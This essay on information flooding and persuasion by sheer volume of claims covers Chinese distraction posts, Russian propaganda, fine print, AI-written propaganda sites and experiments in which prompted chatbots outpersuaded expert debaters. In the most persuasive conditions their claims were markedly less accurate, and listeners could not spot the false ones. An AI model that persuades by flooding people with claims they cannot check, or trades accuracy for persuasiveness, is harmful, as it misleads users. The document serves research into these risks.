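All these errors have to be compared with what people would do without a filter. If a faithful filter picked the 20 headlines that mattered to the woman with ten minutes and 100 headlines, she could judge each of the 20 carefully and would be less likely to miss the correction of a false story. Filters can also correct mistakes directly. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant that was always right persuaded between 80% and 95% of the students who disagreed with it, although they had been very confident in their wrong answers.

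The election tests do not show whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed, because they did not measure how often voters make mistakes without chatbots. A voter might otherwise rely on a cousin's memory of a deadline. If the cousin is wrong 30% of the time, an assistant that is wrong 14% of the time would help. The same assistant would do harm if the voter would otherwise have read the state's official page.

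People could limit the damage by checking the filter, but this takes some of the attention that the filter was supposed to save. How much it takes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an assistant reads 205 articles about a hospital merger and summarises five. If each article takes three minutes to read, a patient can check the summary against those five in 15 minutes. To be sure that the other 200 contained nothing important, she would have to read them all, which would take ten hours.

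She could instead read 20 of the 200 rejected articles, chosen at random, in an hour. If the assistant had wrongly rejected 20 articles, she would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. But if it had left out only one that mattered, such as a report that the emergency department will close, her chance of finding it would be 10%. Spot checks can therefore expose a filter that is badly biased across many articles, but they give little protection against someone who only needs to hide one fact.

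Checking is much quicker when the user knows exactly which fact she needs and where to find it. A voter can confirm a registration deadline on an official website in about a minute. Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the *Washington Post* that people should do this, but "that's not where consumers are going".

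## Burying facts under posts, documents and fine print

Flooding means deliberately releasing large amounts of material so that people miss a particular fact, give it less weight or doubt it. It can sometimes hide a fact even when the people doing it don't control the filter and so can't leave the fact out.

Suppose a council puts 40 documents about a planned incinerator online, and two of them mention that its fumes will exceed the legal limit. A resident has time to read 20, which she picks at random. The chance that she misses the first of the two is 20/40, and if she does, the chance that she also misses the second is 19/39. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance that she misses both, so she has a 76% chance of reading at least one.

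If the council adds 360 harmless documents, her chance of missing both rises to 380/400 × 379/399, or 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of reading at least one. She would have to read about 200 documents to get back to 76%. The council has not removed or contradicted anything, and it can truthfully say that everything is online. If she needs both documents, for example because one gives the legal limit and the other gives the expected fumes, her chance of success falls even more sharply, from 24% to 0.24%.

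Real readers choose what to read, and they talk to each other. The resident could search for "fumes", which would help unless the new documents use the word too. She could also share the work. If ten neighbours each read 20 random documents out of the 400, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will find a mention of the fumes and can tell the rest. A fact is therefore harder to hide from a community than from one person, unless the flood of documents also makes the neighbours less willing to believe whoever finds it.

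### Four effects on a reader

Added material can affect the resident in at least four ways, and different material suits each of them.

| Effect | What happens to the resident | Material that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the fact | She never opens either document about the fumes | Anything that uses up her reading time |
| Diluting it | She reads about the fumes, but they count for little in her overall view | Favourable details about jobs and cheap heating |
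| Making it look disputed | She reads about the fumes and thinks that experts disagree | Contradictory claims about the fumes |
| Tiring her | She stops following the subject | Long, repetitive or confusing material about the incinerator |

Dilution works on people who judge by an overall impression. If a restaurant has eight five-star reviews and two one-star reviews that report food poisoning, its average is 4.2. Adding 90 fake five-star reviews raises the average to 4.9, although both reports are still there. A customer who avoids any restaurant with reported food poisoning will still avoid this one if she finds the reports.

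Making people miss a fact usually takes a lot of material, but two or three contrary reports may be enough to make the fact look disputed. Tiredness can last longer than the other effects, because people who have given up on a subject will also miss later news about it.

### Distraction in China

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, studies how the Chinese government controls information without always forbidding it. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides its methods into three kinds:

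- Fear: the government threatens or punishes people for what they say. It mostly uses this against journalists, activists and people with many followers.
- Friction: the government makes information slower or more expensive to reach, for instance by blocking foreign websites or having companies delete posts.
- Flooding: the government produces distracting material to compete with news that reflects badly on it. Newspapers, for example, receive instructions to coordinate their articles during important political meetings.

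Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax on information because they add to the time or money people need to get it. Anyone in China can get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), but surveys found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents used one. Most people who knew about VPNs but didn't use one said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble. Very few mentioned fear. Only half of urban internet users knew that the blocks existed. Roberts told Farrell in an interview, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding both redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

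People will make the extra effort to find information if they care enough about it. When the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people in mainland China downloaded what Roberts and William Hobbs believe were millions of VPNs. Many then used them to visit other blocked sites, including Wikipedia. The theory of rational inattention would predict this, since higher stakes make more searching worthwhile. Flooding is therefore least likely to work during crises, although Roberts finds that the government seems to increase it then.

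The best evidence about what the Chinese government posts online comes from emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014. They belonged to the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts that people had written for the office while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50c party", because of a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight American cents) per post. Almost all of the writers in the archive worked for government agencies, and King and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid them by the post.

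In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, King and colleagues found none that argued with the government's critics or taunted foreign countries. Journalists and academics had assumed that these writers argue with critics. King and colleagues estimate that about 80% of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. They then looked for similar accounts in other counties and again found mostly cheerleading. They also asked the owners of some of these accounts, by private message, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government writers and 19% of other users.

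The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. pointing out three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it had told its superiors that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim is to distract people from events that could lead to protests. The Shanshan emails fit this well. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts about heroes and martyrs around a festival for honouring the dead, is harder to interpret. Officials worry about protests at that festival, but a government might post about martyrs then anyway.

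King and colleagues estimate that government writers across China produced 448 million posts in 2013. They started with a year of leaked posts, adjusted upward for accounts missing from the archive, and scaled the result by the number of internet users, first to the province and then to the country. But they use two different figures for the province's internet users, about 20 million and 14.7 million. Using either figure throughout would give about 328 million posts.

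King and colleagues estimate that 212 million of the 448 million posts went to commercial sites, where people published about 80 billion posts a year. They made up roughly one in 380 posts on those sites. The researchers' figure of one in 178 also counts the posts on government websites. If the posts were spread evenly, they would hardly make anyone miss anything, since the council needed nine new documents for every old one to reduce the resident's chance from 76% to 10%. They could bury something only at particular times and in particular places, such as the comments on a local government page during a riot. King and colleagues say they cannot measure how distracting the posts were.

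### Contradictory stories from Russia

Cheerleading avoids the subject that the government wants people to forget, while Russian propaganda often addresses it directly and offers several incompatible accounts. Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, describe propaganda sent in large volumes through many channels, quickly and repeatedly, with no commitment to truth or consistency. For example, after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine, propagandists put out many alternative explanations and accusations, partly to see which would catch on, according to RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016).

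Christopher Paul, a social scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives two reasons why this might work. One is that people find a message more persuasive when they hear it often and from many sources, as with the illusory truth effect. The other is that people surrounded by unreliable sources may start to distrust the reliable ones too. The first would lead people to believe more of the false stories, while the second would lead them to believe less of everything.

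The tactic's fame and its practitioners' confidence don't prove that it works. Consultants and intelligence officers have good reason to exaggerate their success. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, said he had never seen any analysis of how often the agency's disinformation operations succeeded.

### An experiment with six posts

Szegőfi, Altay and Heintz (2026) tested the tactic directly in *‘Flooding’ using disinformation*. They expected contradictory claims to make people uncertain about a subject. People would then estimate how much effort it would take to work out the truth, and stop updating their beliefs if the effort seemed too great. In particular, a flood would reduce belief in true claims without increasing belief in false ones. These predictions draw on work by Mercier and others on how people guard against misleading messages, and differ from Gilbert's view that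 overloaded people believe what they hear.

The researchers recruited 2,607 Americans online and registered their main predictions in advance. About half the participants saw an imitation of an X feed about sunscreen, and the rest saw one about genetically modified organisms (GMOs). In each group, some participants saw one true post and one false one, while others saw one true post and five false ones. The researchers drew the true post at random from a set of five so that the result would not depend on a single claim.

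True posts always came from people with relevant expertise, such as dermatologists, and false posts from people without it, such as lifestyle coaches. Real propagandists would make their sources look more credible. Szegőfi and colleagues wanted to see whether the claims alone would affect participants even when they could easily tell which sources to trust.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "GMOs are safe to consume". They also rated the accuracy of the true post and one of the false posts, and how hard it was to work out what was going on with the subject. All ratings ran from 1 to 7, with 4 for "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". The table shows how the ratings of people who saw five false posts differed from those of people who saw one.

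| Rating | Sunscreen | GMOs |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the product | +0.14 | −0.17 (safe to eat), −0.19 (safe for the environment) |
| Accuracy of the true post | −0.22 | −0.15 (could be chance) |
| Accuracy of the false post | +0.23 | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Difficulty of working out what is going on | +0.52 | +0.21 |

Only the feeling of overload increased clearly in both experiments. In the sunscreen experiment, participants who saw more false posts also became worse at telling true posts from false ones. Their average ratings of the two differed by 1.07 points, compared with 1.52 among those who saw one false post. Yet they ended up with a slightly better opinion of sunscreen, the opposite of the prediction.

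Participants in the GMO experiment did become less favourable towards GMOs. The fall in ratings of true posts was also statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for participants' prior opinions, at 0.18 or 0.20 points depending on which opinion they adjusted for. Szegőfi and colleagues conclude that flooding affects even people who start with a favourable view. But the models they report estimate only an average effect across all participants, so they don't show how strongly flooding affected that group.

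Szegőfi and colleagues think that flooding pushes people towards "I don't know". The sunscreen ratings fit this, since the average for true posts fell from 5.22 towards 4, the middle of the scale, and the average for false posts rose towards 4 from 3.70. The GMO ratings fit less well, because the average for false posts was already 4.09 and moved slightly further from the middle. They suggest that the topics differed because it is easier to make an existing controversy look worse than to create one. Americans already disagree about GMOs, whereas a surprising attack on sunscreen may just make people curious.

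The result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that five false claims about GMOs persuade people better than one. Participants who saw more false posts saw more posts in total, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of volume from that of falsehood. Researchers could test this by adding a group that sees one true post, one false post and four posts about something else. If that group also became less sure of the true post, volume alone would explain part of the effect.

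Szegőfi and colleagues tested whether people find a fact less credible when it appears among contrary claims. The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation for true posts about sunscreen. The experiments could not test whether people miss a fact among many posts, because participants had only six short posts to read and the researchers directed them to the true one when asking about it. The researchers also did not measure whether people lost interest in the subject or stopped acting on what they knew.

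### Contracts, prices and disclosures

Businesses have an advantage over propagandists because customers often have to accept a document to get what they want. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictional social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this.

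The students had little at stake, and a court would not enforce such a clause. Real shoppers seem to read even less. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

Some economists have argued that this need not matter, because a minority of careful customers can protect everyone else. If enough of them leave a company over its bad terms or high prices, the company has to improve its offer to all its customers.

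Suppose two phone companies share 1,000 customers equally. Each charges $30 a month for a service that costs $20 to provide, so each makes $5,000 a month. If one company cuts its price to $29, it wins every customer who compares prices and keeps half of those who don't. If 80% compare, it will have 900 customers and make $8,100. If only 5% compare, it will have 525 customers and make $4,725, less than it made at the higher price. The cut raises its profit only if more than about 11% of customers compare.

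Both companies can therefore gain if their prices are too complicated for most people to compare, even if only one of them caused the confusion. In Bruce Carlin's model of this incentive, published in *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (2009), sellers choose both how high to set their prices and how complicated to make them. Extra complexity leaves more customers unable to identify the best deal. When more sellers enter the market, sellers make their prices more complicated, so added competition may help customers less than expected.

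Sellers can also exploit tiredness. In *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation* (2012), Glenn Ellison and Alexander Wolitzky assume that each extra minute of shopping is more unpleasant than the last. In their model, a shop that takes a long time to reveal its price leaves customers less willing to visit another. For example, a customer who has spent forty minutes getting a total price from one car dealer may buy there to avoid doing it again.

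Companies may also disclose too much because they fear being sued for disclosing too little. The US Supreme Court warned in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 case about what companies must tell their shareholders, that this fear could lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Shareholders can then miss important facts even if the managers only meant to be cautious.

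Lawyers sometimes hide a damaging document by handing over so many others that the other side may not find it before the trial. American federal rules limit this by making parties either sort documents to match the requests or supply them in the order they normally keep them. Large volumes of documents can also slow down a public body that has to read everything it receives.

### What AI has changed

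Propagandists can now use language models for the kind of writing that government employees did for the Zhanggong office. The clearest measurement of the difference this makes comes from DC Weekly, a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. It copied articles from other sites almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. Some published articles still contained notes from the model, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump.

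Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the change. Daily output was 2.4 times higher afterwards than in the site's busiest earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. Other things may have changed at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

Wack and colleagues also asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine from one period or the other. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were not significantly less persuasive, and readers found the website equally credible. The site could therefore use AI to publish more without an obvious loss of quality, even with a model that is now several generations old.

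Wack and colleagues think most of these articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, so they probably weren't meant to bury anything. More than a dozen of them were invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The propagandists wanted people to notice that story, and they used the volume of articles to make it credible.

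*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) finds similar methods in French articles attributed to the Russian operation Storm-1516. The articles contain leaked instructions and repeated passages, which are direct evidence that a language model helped to write them. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles across about 150 domains in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Some researchers suspect that the network was writing more for chatbots and their training data than for people, as in the contamination that Scala describes.

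Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the word "slopaganda", the title of their paper, for propaganda made with mass-produced AI content. They also cite a *Guardian* report that News Corp Australia was using AI to produce 3,000 local stories a week. A large volume of AI text is therefore not by itself evidence of an attempt to mislead.

Around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people about how AI is used in political campaigns (*Generative Propaganda*, 2025). In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who track manipulation, and in India also to consultants and influencers who produce political content. Many had expected a wave of deepfakes, realistic fabrications of things candidates never said or did, but they saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared legal trouble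 or damage to their reputations, and an obvious cartoon could still get their message across.

AI was more useful for producing many versions of one message. Campaigns used to have people paste identical text, which fact-checkers and platforms could easily spot. An Indian influencer said ChatGPT varies the wording enough to make a coordinated campaign look less like spam. Daepp and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people are more likely to see a real consensus in varied posts than in copied ones. Varied posts would therefore exploit the popularity shortcut as well as add volume. AI also helped small teams work in several languages and turn text into video, which fact-checkers find harder to search.

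Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, called the result "crowding out" and compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which a website receives so many requests that it cannot respond to real users. In one case, the English version of a government alert about a satellite mistakenly mentioned a missile, and a burst of posts followed, with variations produced by AI. The interviews show what people dealing with the problem firsthand saw and feared, but not how many voters missed information as a result.

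AI can also help people find what someone has buried. A lawyer can have a model search a million pages for a damaging email, which should make dumping documents on the other side less effective. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) brought together 43 safety specialists, who expected attackers to pull ahead at first and better defences to follow.

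### Whether the extra volume reaches anyone

More posts help a propagandist only if people see them. AI companies publish some of the best recent information on this, because they can see what people ask their models to do. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in and manage interactions on several social media platforms.

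Few of these efforts seem to have found a large audience through AI content alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that when posts did attract attention, the popularity of the accounts that published them was a more likely cause than the use of AI. OpenAI put one apparently China-linked campaign in the lowest category on a scale of how far campaigns spread, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider public. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its products does little harm, and it cannot see campaigns that run on other companies' models.

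The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a much larger operation before the American election of 2016, using Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 American users with the posts in their feeds. They estimated that at least 32 million American users could have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the election.

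One per cent of the users in the study received 70% of the posts from the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from these accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting.

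The study was not an experiment, so it cannot rule out small effects, and it covered only one platform, years before propagandists had language models. It also measured changes in opinion, not whether people had missed facts. But its figures can be used to estimate how many posts it would take to flood a busy feed. To outnumber posts from news media and politicians nine to one, as the council's new documents outnumbered the old ones, the Russian accounts would have had to put about 1,270 posts a day into each user's feed.

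On a local page with 40 comments, 360 new ones would have the same effect. A handful of officials could write that many in an evening, and a language model could do it in minutes. A flood of comments is therefore more likely to bury a complaint about one town's water than news of a national scandal, and far fewer journalists and researchers are likely to be watching the local page.

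## Persuasion by the number of claims

Making many claims can also help someone win an argument without hiding any information. A salesman, for example, can talk too fast for his customer to check each claim.

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments can persuade people regardless of the arguments' quality. Students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. According to *Top 10 Reasons*, one strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam, and one weak argument was that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

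As in Petty and Cacioppo's 1981 experiment on expertise, students expected the exam either the following year or in ten years. According to a Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, students with ten years to go were more persuaded when there were more arguments, whether the arguments were strong or weak. For students who might have to take the exam, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, but adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

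People may treat longer arguments as stronger because they have learned that a good case usually takes longer to make. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) tested this with 120 students in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They first counted how many facts and personal experiences each student could list about preserving the environment. A week or two later, the students read three arguments against preservation. Some read versions about twice as long as the others, with more detail but essentially the same information.

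The longer version moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale among the students who had listed the least, while the difference was about 0.1 points among those who had listed the most. This contrast could be due to chance, since only 8 to 14 students in each group read each version.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found nearly the opposite of what Petty and Cacioppo found. Students read either two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments, while the others responded only to how likeable the speaker was. The less involved students may have ignored the number of arguments because the speaker's manner was an easier cue. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports another comparison of nine arguments with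 three, which found no significant effect of number alone.

There are also doubts about the wider theory. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) reports that a large replication project failed to reproduce another of Petty and Cacioppo's classic findings, but that a revised version of the experiment then reproduced it. The number of arguments probably sways some people who know or care little about a subject, but it is hard to predict from these experiments when it will.

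### What makes chatbots persuasive

A chatbot can write claims much faster than anyone can check them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, that measured how well chatbots persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

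Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, and moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic conversation about the listener's experiences. Tailoring the conversation to personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points on average.

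Hackenburg and colleagues then counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims, such as "crime fell by 4% last year", in more than 91,000 conversations. A statement like "we owe it to our children" would not count. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions, which combined different models, training methods and prompts.

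"Explained" has only its statistical meaning here. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident. Another of their results suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used its choices in the conversation. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from choosing better replies.

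Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether it helps to tell people that a chatbot intends to persuade them. It used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments, on 60 of the same statements. Its chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in 2025. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the comparison is rough because 0.70 is an average across all the 2025 conditions.

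### The cost in accuracy

An AI model with web search rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy fell in the most persuasive conditions. For example, when one version of GPT-4o received the prompt to supply evidence, the accuracy of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated which combinations of model, prompt and training would persuade people most. The table compares these with the average condition. The figures in the last two rows are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate or inaccurate.

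| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

Someone who talked to the most persuasive models would therefore read about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. Anyone who wanted to correct the conversation afterwards would have to find the six or seven false claims among 22.

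The false claims don't seem to explain why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its effect on opinions fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 claims runs out of well-supported ones.

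The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

### Chatbots against debaters

Early studies suggested that people and language models were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven of them, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was practically zero, although results varied widely between studies.

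Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

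Ordinary people recruited online moved listeners' opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models, all prompted to supply evidence, did better than every human group. In the first two experiments, they moved opinions by about 13.9 points.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote slightly longer messages and made 54% more claims, but became only about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

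In the same experiment, the researchers limited the AI in some conversations to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. With these limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Claims per conversation | Points behind unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
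| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| AI with human limits | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The claim counts for the debaters follow from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly because it could supply so much information. But the limits changed several things at once, any of which could have made the AI less persuasive. Conversations with the AI lasted about 6.5 exchanges with or without the limits, so the AI's total per conversation fell from about 1,900 words to 350. The number of claims fell by two thirds, and participants waited a minute and a half for each reply.

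Listeners' ratings support the explanation based on information. The limits lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much listeners had learned by nearly 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only about half as much. When the researchers included both words and claims in one statistical model, claims were more closely associated with persuasion.

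But the number of claims alone doesn't easily explain the results in the table. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole 4.2-point loss, each halving would reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points. The coached debaters, who made about 5 claims, should then have been more than 3 points less persuasive than the limited AI, which made 12, but they were just as persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims persuaded more, or the limits made the AI less persuasive in some other way, for instance by forcing it to leave out explanations.

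### Whether listeners notice false claims

Listeners in the 2026 experiments apparently could not recognise false claims. If they could, a persuader would gain little by making more of them. After each conversation, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

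This rating is an imperfect test of what people noticed, since a listener may think a partner is mistaken without thinking he made something up. But the claims' persuasive effect supports the same conclusion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. With so few groups, the exact figures are uncertain.

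The setting made it difficult to check claims. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,900 words takes about eight minutes, which leaves six for writing replies and checking 37 claims, or less than ten seconds per claim. The platform also disabled copying and pasting, so people had to retype a claim to look it up. It ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes, so stopping to read a government report could have ended the conversation.

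### Four explanations

These conditions fit the overload explanation, in which many claims persuade people because they don't have time to check them all. At least three other explanations also fit the link between the number of claims and persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not distinguish between those three.

One possible reason several claims can persuade better than one is that each informs the listener a little. A woman who opposes a new tram line may change her mind after learning what it would cost, how many people would use it and how it would affect traffic. Three facts are then more persuasive than one because they are better evidence, even if she isn't overloaded.

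A longer list may also persuade because it is more likely to include a claim that matters to a listener, even if most of the claims do nothing. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of changing her mind. Then 12 claims have a 46% chance of changing it, and 37 claims have an 85% chance. Doubling the number to 74 would raise the chance only to 98%, so each extra claim would add less than the one before.

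The last explanation is that people treat the number of claims as a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students apparently did. Listeners may hardly consider the claims themselves and conclude that anyone with so much to say must have a good case. This explanation fits well with overload, because people who cannot assess the claims have more reason to count them.

Whether this method counts as manipulation depends on why it works. A persuader who wins people over with accurate and relevant facts isn't manipulating them, however many facts he offers. He is manipulating them if he relies on their inability to check his claims, or on the length of the list to impress them.

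The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. These people may rely more on the number of claims, as the students with little to list relied on length in Wood and colleagues' experiment, or they may have had more to learn.

The results on accuracy count against the version of the first explanation in which people change their minds because they become better informed. If that were the reason, accurate claims should persuade them more than inaccurate ones, but the two were about equally persuasive. Listeners may still have weighed each claim as evidence, assuming it was true. In that case they would have reasoned well from false premises, which overload would also lead them to do.

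### Testing fewer claims

Experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, come closer to separating these explanations. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model then argued against it. When the model had the usual instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale.

When the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and averaged less than one specific factual claim per conversation. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers were much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. So factual content seems to matter, and fluent writing or a friendly manner can't easily replace it.

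Reducing the amount of content had no such effect. Another group talked to a model told to keep its replies as short as possible. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer replies.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a small loss of persuasiveness. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the 2025 experiments on politics, making 8.5 fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points. The interval in *Just the Facts* runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more, which makes a loss of that size unlikely. But the effect of each claim may differ between political opinions and conspiracy theories.

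These results best fit the idea that people respond to the particular claims that matter to them. The participants had told the model why they believed the theory, so it could answer those reasons. For example, a man who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear that it hung from a horizontal rod, while ten other facts about the Apollo programme may add little. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. A political persuader who doesn't know a listener's reasons may have to try many claims to find one that works.

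Costello and colleagues conclude that a large effect doesn't require information overload. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because even the short conversations contained nearly 18 claims, more than most people could check in one sitting.

A direct test would give everyone the same claims but vary how much time and help they had to check them. If 37 claims persuaded people just as much when they had an afternoon and a search engine as when they had 14 minutes, overload could not be the main reason for the claims' effect. If the extra time made people reject the false claims while the true ones still persuaded them, overload would explain why false claims persuade people so well when they are in a hurry. None of these experiments varied checking time in this way.

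### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their political opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

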